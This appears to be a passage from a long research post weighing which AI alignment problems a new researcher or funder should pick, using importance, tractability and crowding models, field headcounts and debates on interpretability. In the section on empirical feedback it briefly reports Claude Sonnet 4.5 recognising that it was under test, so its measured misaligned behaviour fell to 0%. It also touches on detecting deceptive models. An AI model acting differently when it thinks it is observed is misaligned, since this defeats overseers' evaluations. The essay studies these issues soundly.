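Returns may also stay constant. Kwa's example is a pile of trash in a backyard, where each person hauls away about the same amount however many others are helping. Neglectedness then doesn't matter, and one can simply multiply importance by the share of the problem that one person solves. A commenter objects that only so many trucks fit in a backyard. To cover cases where returns don't diminish, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replace neglectedness with "leverage", which *ITN framework* describes as the effect of existing work on the value of more work.

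### Redrawing a problem's boundary

A commenter on Kwa's post uses a formula to show why a problem's boundary has no effect on what the next researcher adds. Let *R* be the number of researchers, *U* the good done by solving the whole problem and *u′* the good that one more researcher would do. Then tractability is *u′R*/*U*, and

importance × tractability × neglectedness = *U* × (*u′R*/*U*) × (1/*R*) = *u′*

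The size of the whole problem, *U*, cancels out.

Another commenter suspects that people choose their definitions so that problems look mostly unsolved. Fewer than 10% of the world's people are undernourished, but nobody describes undernourishment as over 90% solved. Comparing tractability scores on their own may therefore reveal more about how people defined the problems than about how easy it is to make progress on them.

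Guessing a problem's tractability instead of working it out can make a plan look better than it is. Kwa's rule of thumb is that most problems worth considering are within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability. *ITN 201*, a 2025 post by Lizka, shows how relying on this rule can mislead, using a trick she calls the "cause-stuffing pump". Suppose a plan would vaccinate 100 people, and someone redefines the problem to include another 100,000 who are extremely hard to reach, perhaps because they live in a war zone. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important, and it is still neglected because hardly anybody is trying to reach the people who were added. If the rule of thumb limits the fall in tractability to a factor of 100, the plan looks ten times better, even though it would still vaccinate the same 100 people.

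This can happen by accident, because a broad description of a slow-feedback problem can easily include things that nobody knows how to begin. Lizka's remedy is to count only the part of the problem that the proposed approach could solve with unlimited effort. Suppose keeping superintelligent systems safe is worth 600 units, and a complete theory of stable aims would remove a tenth of the danger. The theory's importance is then 60 units, not 600.

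Another easy mistake is to count too few people. Lizka gives the example of "improving institutional decision-making". Many people help make institutions saner without using that name for their work, so the easiest opportunities may already be taken. If we use the value of saner institutions as the importance but count only the people who use the name, we leave the others out. In the worked example, suppose 10 people say they work on the slow problem, but the equivalent of another 30 contribute from neighbouring fields. Including them lowers the next researcher's advantage on the slow problem from 4.5 to about 1.1.

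80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people deliberately trying to solve the problem. It says this is acceptable if the tractability score is adjusted to match, because doubling a small direct effort won't accomplish much where others have already tried many of the promising approaches. For example, it thinks most progress on preventing ageing has probably come from biomedical research with other aims.

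Even with consistent boundaries, a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look better than a broad one. 80,000 Hours says malaria will look more pressing than global health because malaria is an especially promising part of it. The difference is real, and a newcomer can take advantage of it by working on malaria. But anyone who compares sycophancy with "slow-feedback problems" in general is comparing one promising problem with an average of good and bad ones. A fairer comparison would be between sycophancy and the best slow problem the same researcher could work on.

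### When the factors aren't independent

A problem may be neglected because it is hard, yet people often estimate importance, tractability and neglectedness as if they were independent. A commenter on Kwa's post looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and rejected it because there were no organisations to fund. Money might eventually have created some, but the commenter doubted that the returns would be logarithmic.

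80,000 Hours says that neglect is a good sign only if others have ignored the problem for bad reasons. It thinks this is common, for instance because society gives too little weight to the interests of future generations. Few people may work on the theory of stable aims because the benefits are distant, or because capable people looked at it, saw no way to make progress and chose something else. In the second case, it would be a mistake to keep the 2% per doubling while also counting the fact that the problem has only ten researchers fully in its favor. If the true figure is 0.4%, the next researcher adds slightly less on the slow problem than on the fast one, even with researchers split 10 to 90.

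The value of working on one problem can also depend on progress on another. In *Economy of Research*, Peirce considers kinds of information that are useful only in combination, and concludes that people should keep investigating them until the least profitable kind yields little or no profit. A theory of stable aims and a quick experimental test might be related like this if researchers need the theory to decide what the test should measure and need the test to apply the theory. A formula that scores them separately would miss most of the value of whichever was further behind. Peirce also considers kinds of knowledge that can replace each other. Each deserves less investigation than it would alone, although together they deserve more.

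Small errors compound because the formula multiplies its factors. If someone overestimates the slow problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness by a factor of two each, the result is eight times too high, more than enough to create a false 4.5-fold advantage. The errors may well all be overestimates, since someone enthusiastic about a problem is likely to overrate all three. *ITN 201* calls it "conclusion-laundering" when an estimate turns the author's existing opinion into numbers without adding evidence.

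Lizka trusts these estimates most for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. A theory about future systems and a fault in current chatbots are much less alike. She suggests changing the inputs to see whether the answer holds, and asking what doubling the effort would mean in practice and where the extra effort would go. She also suggests estimating the value of a particular project directly. For a fast problem, an estimator might ask what another person could do with a year of half-hour training runs. For a slow one, they might name the theorem somebody would try to prove and the decision a proof would change.

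### Whose next researcher?

The example so far assumes that every researcher is equally good at both kinds of work. Kitcher makes the same assumption and says his account would be more realistic if it included differences in talent and interest. 80,000 Hours treats personal fit as a bonus on top of the other scores. It says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, and that someone who finds a field totally demotivating will achieve almost nothing in it.

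At a 50-50 split, a typical newcomer adds half as much on the slow problem as on the fast one. A theorist who is four times as productive as a typical newcomer on the slow problem, and no better than typical on the fast one, would add twice as much by choosing the slow problem. But if the theorist were also ten times as productive as typical on the fast problem, they would add five times as much by choosing that one. A commenter on Kwa's post makes this point about comparative advantage. The commenter would be surprised if personal fit differed by a factor of 100, and doesn't think being 100 times better than someone else in the same field is much evidence of such a difference.

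Funders face a different choice, because they usually pay for many people and can't assume that all of them will be exceptional theorists. They also have to allow for how their own spending changes the split. Suppose 10 people work on the slow problem and 90 on the fast one, and a funder can pay for 50 more typical researchers. The ideal split for 150 people is 50 on the slow problem and 100 on the fast one, so the funder should put 40 of the new researchers on the slow problem and 10 on the fast one. A single newcomer to the same field would choose the slow problem.

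Several philosophers defend a general version of this point, which Conor Mayo-Wilson and colleagues call the "Independence Thesis". It holds that rules for individual scientists and rules for scientific communities are logically independent, so rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one. A researcher may therefore be right to keep working on the theory of stable aims while a funder is right to pay for more work on sycophancy.

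People are also hard to move between fields, and Kitcher mentions that the difficulty of retraining may keep a community from reaching its best split. Peirce allowed for this when he later returned to the question of how to spend an unrestricted research fund. He thought research should continue where people already had the training and instruments, for as long as they had them. New money should mainly open up new fields, which would probably yield more and keep doing so for longer.

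## Tractability under slow feedback: how much progress the next unit of effort buys

In the worked example, each doubling of effort solved 12% of the fast problem but only 2% of the slow one. Those numbers are only illustrative, so premise 3, that slow feedback lowers what a unit of effort adds, still needs a reason to expect the same pattern in real problems.

Slow feedback makes a problem less tractable, most simply because it leaves a researcher fewer attempts. Someone who finds out within a month that an idea has failed can try twelve ideas in a year, while someone who has to wait a year can try one. This matters most when the research has a deadline, such as the arrival of an AI system that nobody could run safely without the solution.

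Delay also makes errors take more work to fix. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each resting on the one before, and each step has an 80% chance of being right. A researcher who can check each step immediately redoes only the bad ones and finishes after 12.5 steps of work on average. A researcher who only learns at the end whether the whole argument holds, and can't tell which step failed, has to start again after each failure. All ten steps are right in about one try in nine, so the work averages about 93 steps. For a four-step argument, the averages are 5 and about 10, so late checking adds much more work when the argument is long.

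Extra people can't always make up for the lost time. A forester can plant fifty plots at once, each with a different spacing, but has to wait for their results before planting anything that depends on them. Suppose a project has 12 months of work that must happen in order and 12 months of work that researchers can split. One researcher finishes in 24 months, two in 18 and four in 15, but no team can finish in less than 12. Demski's 2025 model of self-modification improved on his 2024 one, so a second theorist probably couldn't have written the later paper while he was writing the earlier one.

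### Counting attempts

A simple model shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose a solution is useful only if it arrives within 36 months, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. A team that makes one attempt a month gets 36 attempts, and a team that makes one a year gets three. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^(number of attempts)

The chance of success is 84% for the team with monthly feedback and 14% for the team with yearly feedback, so making the loop twelve times as long cuts it by a factor of about six. But the effect on later teams is quite different.

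| Percentage points added by | One attempt a month | One attempt a year |
|---|---|---|
| First team | 84 | 14 |
| Second independent team | 13 | 12 |
| Third independent team | 2 | 10 |

Premise 3 is clearly true of the first team, hardly matters for the second, and is false of the third. By the time the third team starts, the fast problem has had 72 attempts and somebody has almost certainly solved it, so the third team can add little. Twelve yearly teams would make 36 attempts between them and have the same 84% chance of solving the problem as one monthly team. In this model, a yearly team makes a twelfth as many attempts as a monthly one, so more teams can join the slow problem before another one adds little.

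The model assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, that teams are independent, and that everyone recognises a success when it happens. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true.

A year-long attempt is presumably better than a month-long one, but it would need a 46% chance of success to make up the whole difference, nine times the original chance. Researchers also learn from their failures, which makes fast feedback look even better. If each failure raised the next attempt's chance of success by one percentage point, the monthly team would have a 74% chance of succeeding within its first year, compared with 46% if it learned nothing. The yearly team's chance over all three years would rise only from 14% to 17%.

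The odds may also depend on whether the approach behind all the attempts can work. Suppose there is an even chance that the team's whole approach is hopeless, and that otherwise each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The first attempt still has a 5% chance overall. But the monthly team's chance over three years falls from 84% to 49%, because all 36 attempts fail if the approach is hopeless, while the yearly team's stays at about 14%. Adding a second team with the same approach would raise the chance of success by 1 percentage point for monthly attempts and 10 for yearly ones.

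A second team adds less if its work isn't independent of the first team's. If half of its attempts repeat the first team's, it adds about 10 points to the fast problem and 6 to the slow one. Repetition is probably easier to avoid when feedback is fast. The AI agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues could read one another's results between half-hour training runs, whereas two theorists might both spend the year on the same bad idea.

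An unreliable test of success does more harm on the fast problem. Suppose the test passes every real solution but also passes 2% of the failures, and a team stops at its first pass. The monthly team then finds a real solution 67% of the time and stops with a false one 25% of the time. The yearly team finds a real solution 14% of the time and stops with a false one 5% of the time. Each extra attempt is another chance to accept a false solution, so fast feedback helps much less if the test is poor.

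### The case for empirical feedback

The best recent argument for premise 3 comes from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025). It explains why a Google DeepMind team abandoned its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal workings. The researchers believe that research with feedback loops "makes faster progress per unit effort than research without them". They would believe this even if artificial general intelligence were 20 years away, because they think long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps.

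"A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" recommends starting with a "North Star", a goal that would really help AI go well, and then choosing a "proxy task", something researchers can measure on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal. A team may also explore out of curiosity, but for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. The team then has to show that its insights are useful for some proxy task. If it can't, it should extend the period once at most and then do something else.

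Their main evidence is their experience with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into components in the hope that people can interpret them. The team spent much of 2024 on these, measuring progress mostly by how closely the components reproduced the original activity. The measure improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error was good for. The researchers learned much more once they tried to use the components for something. For example, they had predicted that a classifier made from the components would cope better with unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't. They eventually gave this line of work a lower priority.

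This is good evidence that informative feedback helps, but weaker evidence that fast feedback does. The team already had a number it could compute and improve, but that number was a poor measure of progress toward the goal. A slow experiment that settled the question might have been more useful than a hundred quick reductions in the error.

A second example favours speed more. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at noticing that it was in a test. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with noticing a test, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, yet it worked better than sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent enormous effort. Nanda and colleagues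 doubt that anyone could have learned this without trying it. They also admit that subtracting the pattern could have caused some of the bad behaviour, although they don't think it did.

All this is one team's account of its own history, with no comparison to a similar team that kept working as before. The researchers who did the Sonnet work also use a somewhat different method, mostly following their curiosity until they understand what is going on. They find objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful before then. Nanda and colleagues consider them unusually good at working this way and don't expect the same to be true of many readers.

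The same post gives a clear example of a very important problem that is still a poor choice for the next researcher. Current models write out much of their reasoning in words (a chain of thought), but future models might reason in strings of numbers that people can't read. Nanda and colleagues think that detecting deception in such a model is extremely important. But they know so little about what these models will look like that they find the problem hard to study productively, and they usually advise waiting when proxies are this limited. That advice makes sense if there will be enough time between the arrival of such models and when somebody needs the answer. Otherwise, it may be better to start now with a poor proxy.

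### Objections and a reply

Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and they want part of the field to keep exploring. They still think the next researcher should take the pragmatic approach, because many researchers prefer basic science for its own sake, so too many are likely to choose it. This argument depends on crowding as well as feedback, and they find it hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is.

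One commenter under the post thinks nobody can foresee what the greatest breakthroughs will be good for. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. He also says that scientific approaches to alignment, unlike engineering ones, would let people know in advance that a solution works. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that such work could substantially reduce the risk. Famous breakthroughs aren't good evidence here, because few people remember the curious researchers who found nothing, and a newcomer could become one of them.

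Leo Gao replies more directly in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He still wants to understand neural networks fully, for two main reasons. First, knowing how a model works inside makes it much easier to tell what is going on, especially when several explanations fit its outward behaviour. Second, powerful future systems will probably look very different from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to them. Someone who knows why an alignment method works can better predict when it will stop working. Without that knowledge, they are like someone fixing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until the fault goes away.

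Gao agrees that good feedback is essential, and says that ambitious interpretability already has it. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each containing 64 channels. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand the result in a day. But these circuits come from new models that they train to be easier to interpret, so the comparison isn't exact. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have thought of, so for now they have to make progress on weaker ones.

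So Gao is mostly disputing that his problem is slow, not premise 3, and he is partly right. Researchers can check within days whether an explanation fits a small model, but they can't check whether the understanding will carry over to systems that don't exist yet, although that carryover is one of his two reasons for wanting it. A commenter objects that modern networks contain too much detail for any human to understand fully, and that if Gao would settle for less, it isn't clear how his approach differs from the pragmatic one.

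Another commenter defends the ambitious approach by pointing to a limit of the pragmatic one. Training a model on a signal from its internals tends to make whatever produces the signal harder to detect. Deeper understanding may be less vulnerable to this problem. The commenter would call an agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, and accepts that such research may seem very limited today. This is a reason to value ambitious work despite slow progress, so it is closer to an objection to premise 4 than to premise 3.

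### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

In the attempts model, every attempt had a 5% chance of success. For many slow problems, nobody knows the right figure to within a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt explained how to reason about such cases in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing a concrete description of human values.

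He supposes that a problem has some difficulty *D*, measured in resources. People solve it completely when they have spent *D*, and not at all before then. They don't know *D*, and he describes them as deeply uncertain if no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000, has more than a 30% chance of containing it. As a rough approximation, he then treats every doubling of effort as equally likely to bring success, between a lower limit *x* and an upper limit *y*. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is the share of those doublings already covered:

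chance of success by *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

The slope of this curve gives the chance that one more unit of effort will succeed, as it looks before anybody starts:

1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*))

Now suppose people have spent *z* without success. They can rule out every difficulty below *z*, which leaves only the part of the range from *z* to *y*. That part had a probability of ln(*y*/*z*) / ln(*y*/*x*), and dividing by it gives

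chance of success from the next unit = 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*z*))

If people have spent 500 researcher-years on a slow problem that might need up to 50,000, the next researcher-year has a chance of 1 / (500 × 4.61), or about 0.00043, of solving it. If they have spent 5,000 researcher-years on a fast problem that might need up to 20,000, the chance is 1 / (5,000 × 1.39), or about 0.00014. The next researcher-year is about three times as likely to solve the slow problem, even though that problem could be much harder, because so little effort has gone into it.

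This assumes that both problems are solvable somewhere within their ranges. If the slow problem has only a one-in-three chance of being solvable within its range, its figure falls to about 0.00014 and the two are equal. Raising its upper limit from 50,000 to 5 million researcher-years would only halve the original figure, because the upper limit appears inside a logarithm. Knowing whether a problem is solvable at all is therefore more important than knowing how hard it might be.

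The formula measures effort and ignores time, so a long wait for evidence doesn't change the result as long as people would recognise a solution. If they wouldn't, 500 researcher-years without an apparent success don't rule anything out. Suppose the slow problem's lower limit was 5 researcher-years. Then there is an even chance that somebody has already found the answer without anyone knowing, and the chance of finding it in the next researcher-year is about 0.00022, half what it would be if people could recognise a solution. It may then be better to spend that year looking for a way to test the existing ideas.

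*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) adds a factor for whether success is plausible at the present stage. Sending people to other stars may well be possible, but nobody will do it with the next million dollars, so this factor is close to zero and the other terms in the formula barely affect the estimate. The factor may also be close to zero for any part of an alignment problem that requires a system nobody has built.

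In that essay, Cotton-Barratt also assumes that somebody will usually solve a solvable problem eventually, so extra work mainly makes the solution arrive sooner. For nuclear fusion, he supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on research, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of finding it by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. Under these assumptions, an extra dollar does about $22 of good.

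This doesn't work as well for a problem with a deadline. Fusion power is worth having a year earlier whenever it comes. But if an AI company needs a theory by year three, getting it in year five instead of year six achieves nothing, while getting it just before the deadline instead of just after could make the difference for almost all of the theory's value.

### Evidence for logarithmic returns

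If every doubling of effort is equally likely to bring success, returns are logarithmic. But this result comes from not knowing how hard a single problem is, so it doesn't show how a whole research field behaves. As evidence about whole fields, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also grown roughly linearly despite exponentially growing resources, although this may have other causes specific to the pharmaceutical industry.

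The pattern may differ in a young field. Cotton-Barratt mentions a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with its total number of contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in new ones. Square-root returns would reduce the advantage of a small field. If two fields are otherwise alike, a newcomer to a field of 10 people adds nine times as much as a newcomer to a field of 90 under logarithmic returns, but only three times as much under square-root returns. However, the number of first-rate contributors may not be a good measure of progress.

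### Kwa's range and its exceptions

Slow feedback can lower tractability only so far if Kwa is right that most problems worth considering are within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts from a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved with each doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks that a thousand times the resources would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of even starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and important problems that easy are rare.

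Differences in tractability within a hundredfold range are still large enough for slow feedback to matter. In the worked example with 10 researchers on the slow problem and 90 on the fast one, lowering the slow problem's tractability by a factor of five was enough to make the fast problem the better choice.

Kwa also makes three exceptions. Returns may be far from logarithmic, the problem may be impossible to solve (as teleportation is if the laws of physics forbid it), or there may be no plan of attack. Even if teleportation is possible, nobody knows which part of physics to study first, and a researcher who picked one would probably get nowhere.

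Commenters on his post disagree about whether alignment is an exception. One estimates that 20 researchers working 20 hours a week for five years would have put in 100,000 hours, and notes that there was still no consensus on a solution. Another cites Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who said the institute saw no "promising angle of attack on the core problem".

Two commenters disagree about a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One says the student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours is probably above 1%, because there might be some trick. The other thinks less than 1% is reasonable if the student has tried every method they know and can't learn any more. They disagree partly about whether a research field is like this student. A field can usually learn something new, so it is less likely to get completely stuck, but it may take a long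 time to find out what to learn.

### When small additions achieve nothing

Under the same post, Cotton-Barratt gives an example in which logarithmic returns obviously fail. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing a vaccine for it. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have noticeably changed the chance of vaccinating billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Early work can still be valuable if it attracts later spending, but in this case far more than $2 million was clearly coming regardless.

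Fin Moorhouse discusses projects of this kind in *Concave and convex altruism*. If most of the gold in a deposit is deep underground, miners get very little from their first efforts, then a lot once they reach the gold, and less again as it runs out. Projects that can't start without an expensive piece of equipment have what he calls a "valley of zero marginal impact", where one more dollar achieves nothing unless others follow.

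Suppose a theory is worth 100 units, but only if five people work on it together. On a fast problem, each of them would add 8 units. The first person to consider the theory would add nothing by working on it alone, so they choose the fast problem. The next four do the same, so together they add 40 units instead of 100, even though each person chose the best option at the margin. Moorhouse suggests that people in this position coordinate, for example by committing money on the condition that enough others do too. A funder who can pay for all five doesn't have this problem.

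Thresholds are less of a problem when nobody knows where they are. If the theory is equally likely to need any number of people from one to ten, the first newcomer has a one-in-ten chance of being enough. That chance is worth 10 units, which is better than 8. Carl Shulman makes this point in a comment on Moorhouse's post, saying that uncertainty about the cost of such projects brings back diminishing returns in expectation. Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty also has diminishing returns in expectation. Only the last unit of effort achieves anything, but each unit has some chance of being the last.

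In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Antonin Broi criticises effective altruism research for assuming diminishing returns and easy early gains, and connects these assumptions with its neglect of interventions that affect large institutions. Changing an institution often depends on winning a decision, so an effort that falls just short may achieve nothing.

Steady progress can also do no good. In *The hidden zero problem*, Budolfson and Spears (2019) calculate the good done by a donation as the product of three factors: how much the donation changes a charity's budget, how much the budget changes what the charity does, and how much good that does. If any factor is zero, the donation does no good, however large the other two are. They are most concerned about the first, which could be zero if, for example, another donor gave less in response.

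Budolfson and Spears are writing about charity, but a similar calculation applies to research. We could multiply how much useful work a newcomer adds, how much that work advances the theory, and how much the advance changes what AI developers do. The last factor might be zero if the theory arrives too late or nobody can apply it. Work on fast-feedback problems can fail in the same way, since a training method that raises a benchmark score does no good if no company uses it or if the score is unrelated to how models behave in real use.

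### Which of these describes alignment theory?

How much progress additional effort would bring depends on the theory and, for the theory of stable aims, on which part of the work we mean. The mathematical part seems closest to a problem of unknown difficulty. Demski has definitions, some results and a next step to take, which is more of a plan than exists for teleportation. Moser and colleagues proved that a perfect gate for self-improvement is impossible, but their proof leaves room for weaker guarantees. The few people who work on tiling directly have also made some progress, so progress does not obviously require a large team. A computer can check a proof quickly, so slow feedback doesn't hold this part back much.

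Progress in applying the mathematics to real AI systems depends much more on reaching a threshold, because a half-finished theory of when to trust a system may give no basis for trusting one. Slow feedback also does the most harm here. If an early assumption about how real systems reason is wrong, theorists may prove many theorems that depend on it before anybody finds out.

Someone deciding whether to join this work should therefore estimate the chance that a usable theory is within reach and would arrive in time. In the example with 500 and 5,000 researcher-years, the slow and fast problems were equally good choices if they were equally important and that chance was one in three. If the slow problem is three times as important, the chance only has to be one in nine. Someone who is optimistic about the proofs but thinks the theory can't be tested before the deadline might reasonably put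 the chance below one in nine.

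## Crowding in quick-loop research: do returns diminish, and how fast?

In the worked example, the slow problem was the better choice for the next researcher when nine-tenths of the field already worked on the fast one, but the fast problem was better when the two had equal numbers of researchers. Premise 4 therefore depends partly on how crowded quick-loop research is and how much that crowding reduces what a newcomer can add.

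### Counting the researchers

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has the equivalent of 604 full-time workers. Another copy gives 620. He found organisations using Google and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's headcount from its website. Adding up his list by category gives the following totals.

| Category | People | Share |
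|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly experimental | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 | 2% |
| Everything else | 98 | 16% |

Of the 12 theorists, eight work on agent foundations and four are at the Alignment Research Center. McAleese lists another ten at MIRI, but only until 2024.

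McAleese's categories are rough because he puts each organisation in only one, so all 40 people he counts at Anthropic are in interpretability. His totals are probably too low as well. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, while McAleese counts 10. The commenter also said that many people, especially at universities, do safety research without calling it that, and that the list leaves out many Chinese groups. Theorists may be missing too, since the list includes a few people who work alone but not Demski.

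The biggest uncertainty is how many people to count at the AI companies. McAleese counts 90 across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by the consultancy Arb Research, estimates that over 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, which means improving a model's behaviour by adjusting its outputs. Most of them are on the teams that turn a raw model into a product. Whether they are alignment researchers is debatable, but they should count towards crowding, because someone who wants to make chatbots less sycophantic is competing with them.

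Arb's figures are very approximate, and its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* page estimates that 2 to 20 people work on supervising strong models with weaker ones. For the year to November 2025, the survey lists 57 papers and posts on attacking current models to see what they do, 44 on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, 10 on agent foundations and 4 on tiling. Quick-loop work produces papers faster, so these counts exaggerate the difference in the number of people working on each topic. The reviewers also say that they mostly capture work on problems "you can write a paper on already", and one reader found that the titles in the entry on his own organisation's work were invented.

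### What the headcount implies

We can roughly test premise 4 by counting people in the four largest categories as quick-loop researchers and the 12 theorists as researchers on slow problems. The quick-loop group then has 494 people, about 41 times as many as the slow group. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the quick-loop count includes interpretability, where some researchers do ambitious work of the kind Gao defends.

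The worked example treats slow problems as three times as important as fast ones. On that assumption, if returns are logarithmic and there are 12 theorists, the next researcher should choose a fast problem only if slow feedback makes work more than about 120 times less productive. If there are actually 50 theorists, the threshold is about 30. Square-root returns, which may suit a young field better, would lower these thresholds to about 19 and 9.

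In the worked example, slow feedback makes a problem six times less tractable. That isn't enough to support premise 4 under any of these assumptions, though a factor of 20 or 30 would be under some of them. So premise 4 holds only if slow problems are much less tractable than in the example, are less important than in the example, or have few places where a newcomer could do anything useful.

The 494 people work on many different faults, but this doesn't help premise 4, because each fault also has only a fraction of the importance.

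Quick-loop research is also getting more crowded. McAleese estimates that the number of technical researchers is growing by 21% a year, which doubles the field every 3.6 years. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling would halve the value of adding one more person to a fixed set of problems.

### The best projects go first

Logarithmic returns are only a summary of several effects of people joining a field. The most familiar is that earlier researchers take the best projects. Suppose ten projects on a fault would do 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 unit of good. The first four researchers take the top four projects, which average 8.5 units, and the fifth researcher adds 6.

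This depends on researchers knowing which projects are best. If they chose at random, the fifth researcher would expect to add 5.5 units, the same as the first. Fast feedback makes the decline steeper, because a week's trial is often enough to tell a promising project from a poor one. Theorists choosing between ten lines of proof have much less evidence, so some of the best may still be available to later arrivals.

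But quick-loop researchers don't always choose the work with the best returns. Arb lists 44 papers and posts on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, published in the year after Nanda's team had spent a long time on those methods and gained little. It lists only three on the pragmatic approach that the team now recommends, though that label is new and other entries include similar work.

### Two teams, one experiment

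Researchers also repeat each other's work. Suppose a fault has 20 equally good projects and each team picks one without asking anybody else. The chance that the next team picks something new is

0.95^(number of teams already at work)

This is 60% with 10 teams, 36% with 20 and 13% with 40. A repeat has some value because it checks the first result, but few results need checking five times.

Teams can avoid much of this by sharing their results, as Chen and colleagues' AI agents do. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' shared forum from a run on sycophancy, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% with the forum. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

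Failures are harder to share than successes. A commenter on Wentworth's essay about the alignment field (discussed below) says that cognitive neuroscientists took a while to discover how much effort they had wasted repeating studies that others had tried and never reported. Alignment researchers can post a failure online without needing a journal to accept it, but they probably still report failures less than successes. This underreporting is worse for work on fast problems in one way, because a crowded field produces many failures that others can repeat.

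### Three months, not the whole result

Suppose a new researcher finds a way to reduce sycophancy, and the method does 1 unit of good a month for five years, after which models have changed too much for it to work. If another team would have found the same method three months later, the researcher has added only 3 of the 60 units.

The true figure may be a little higher, because the other team can now do something else with its three months, provided it hears about the result in time. It may be much higher if there was a real chance that nobody would have found the method. With a one-in-four chance of that, the expected contribution is

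0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 3 = 17.25 units

Most of this comes from the one case in four. A newcomer to a crowded problem should therefore look for a project that others would probably miss, even if it is somewhat less promising.

By the same reasoning, an extra person speeds up a result less when more people are already working on it. Suppose the work divides perfectly. If four people would reach a result in 12 months, a fifth brings it forward by 2.4 months, to 9.6 months. If a hundred people would reach a larger result in 12 months, one more brings it forward by less than four days.

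Commercial motives make it more likely that somebody else would have found the result. A company loses customers if its chatbot flatters them into bad decisions or follows instructions hidden in a web page, so it has reason to fix these faults without charitable funding. According to Arb, most of the industry pays for iterative alignment. Nobody has a comparable reason to pay for a theory of tiling.

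But a company may keep its fix to itself, or fix only the part of the fault that users notice. Arb Research says that Chinese companies often don't attempt even ordinary safeguards. A cheap method that anyone can copy might help there, if those companies chose to use it.

### Wentworth's streetlight

John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that researchers crowd into easy problems for reasons that have little to do with how valuable those problems are. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

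His main explanation is that researchers who see they are getting nowhere leave the field, while those with results to show stay. He illustrates this with two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge. He has modest results to show, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob has made progress on something, but very hard to measure how much he has helped humanity survive.

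Wentworth adds that newcomers turn away from a hard problem as soon as they can't see how to approach it, and find a justification afterwards. He also thinks company leaders favour whichever account of the risks lets them keep racing.

He grants that the easy problems could be the right ones under his selection story. He assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong problems and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. So the essay explains how the field could drift towards problems where progress is visible, but it isn't evidence of how much useful work remains on them.

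It also challenges premise 4 less than it first appears to. Alice made no progress on the hard problem, and Wentworth thinks this is normal for the people the field recruits. He believes they are mostly ordinary science and engineering students, while progress requires roughly the skills of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. If he is right, a typical next researcher would add almost nothing on the hard problems, however few people work on them. He wants to recruit different people, and he would say that the typical researcher adds almost nothing on the easy problems either. A commenter involved in MATS disputes his description of the recruits, saying that only about 20% of the program's recent scholars were undergraduates.

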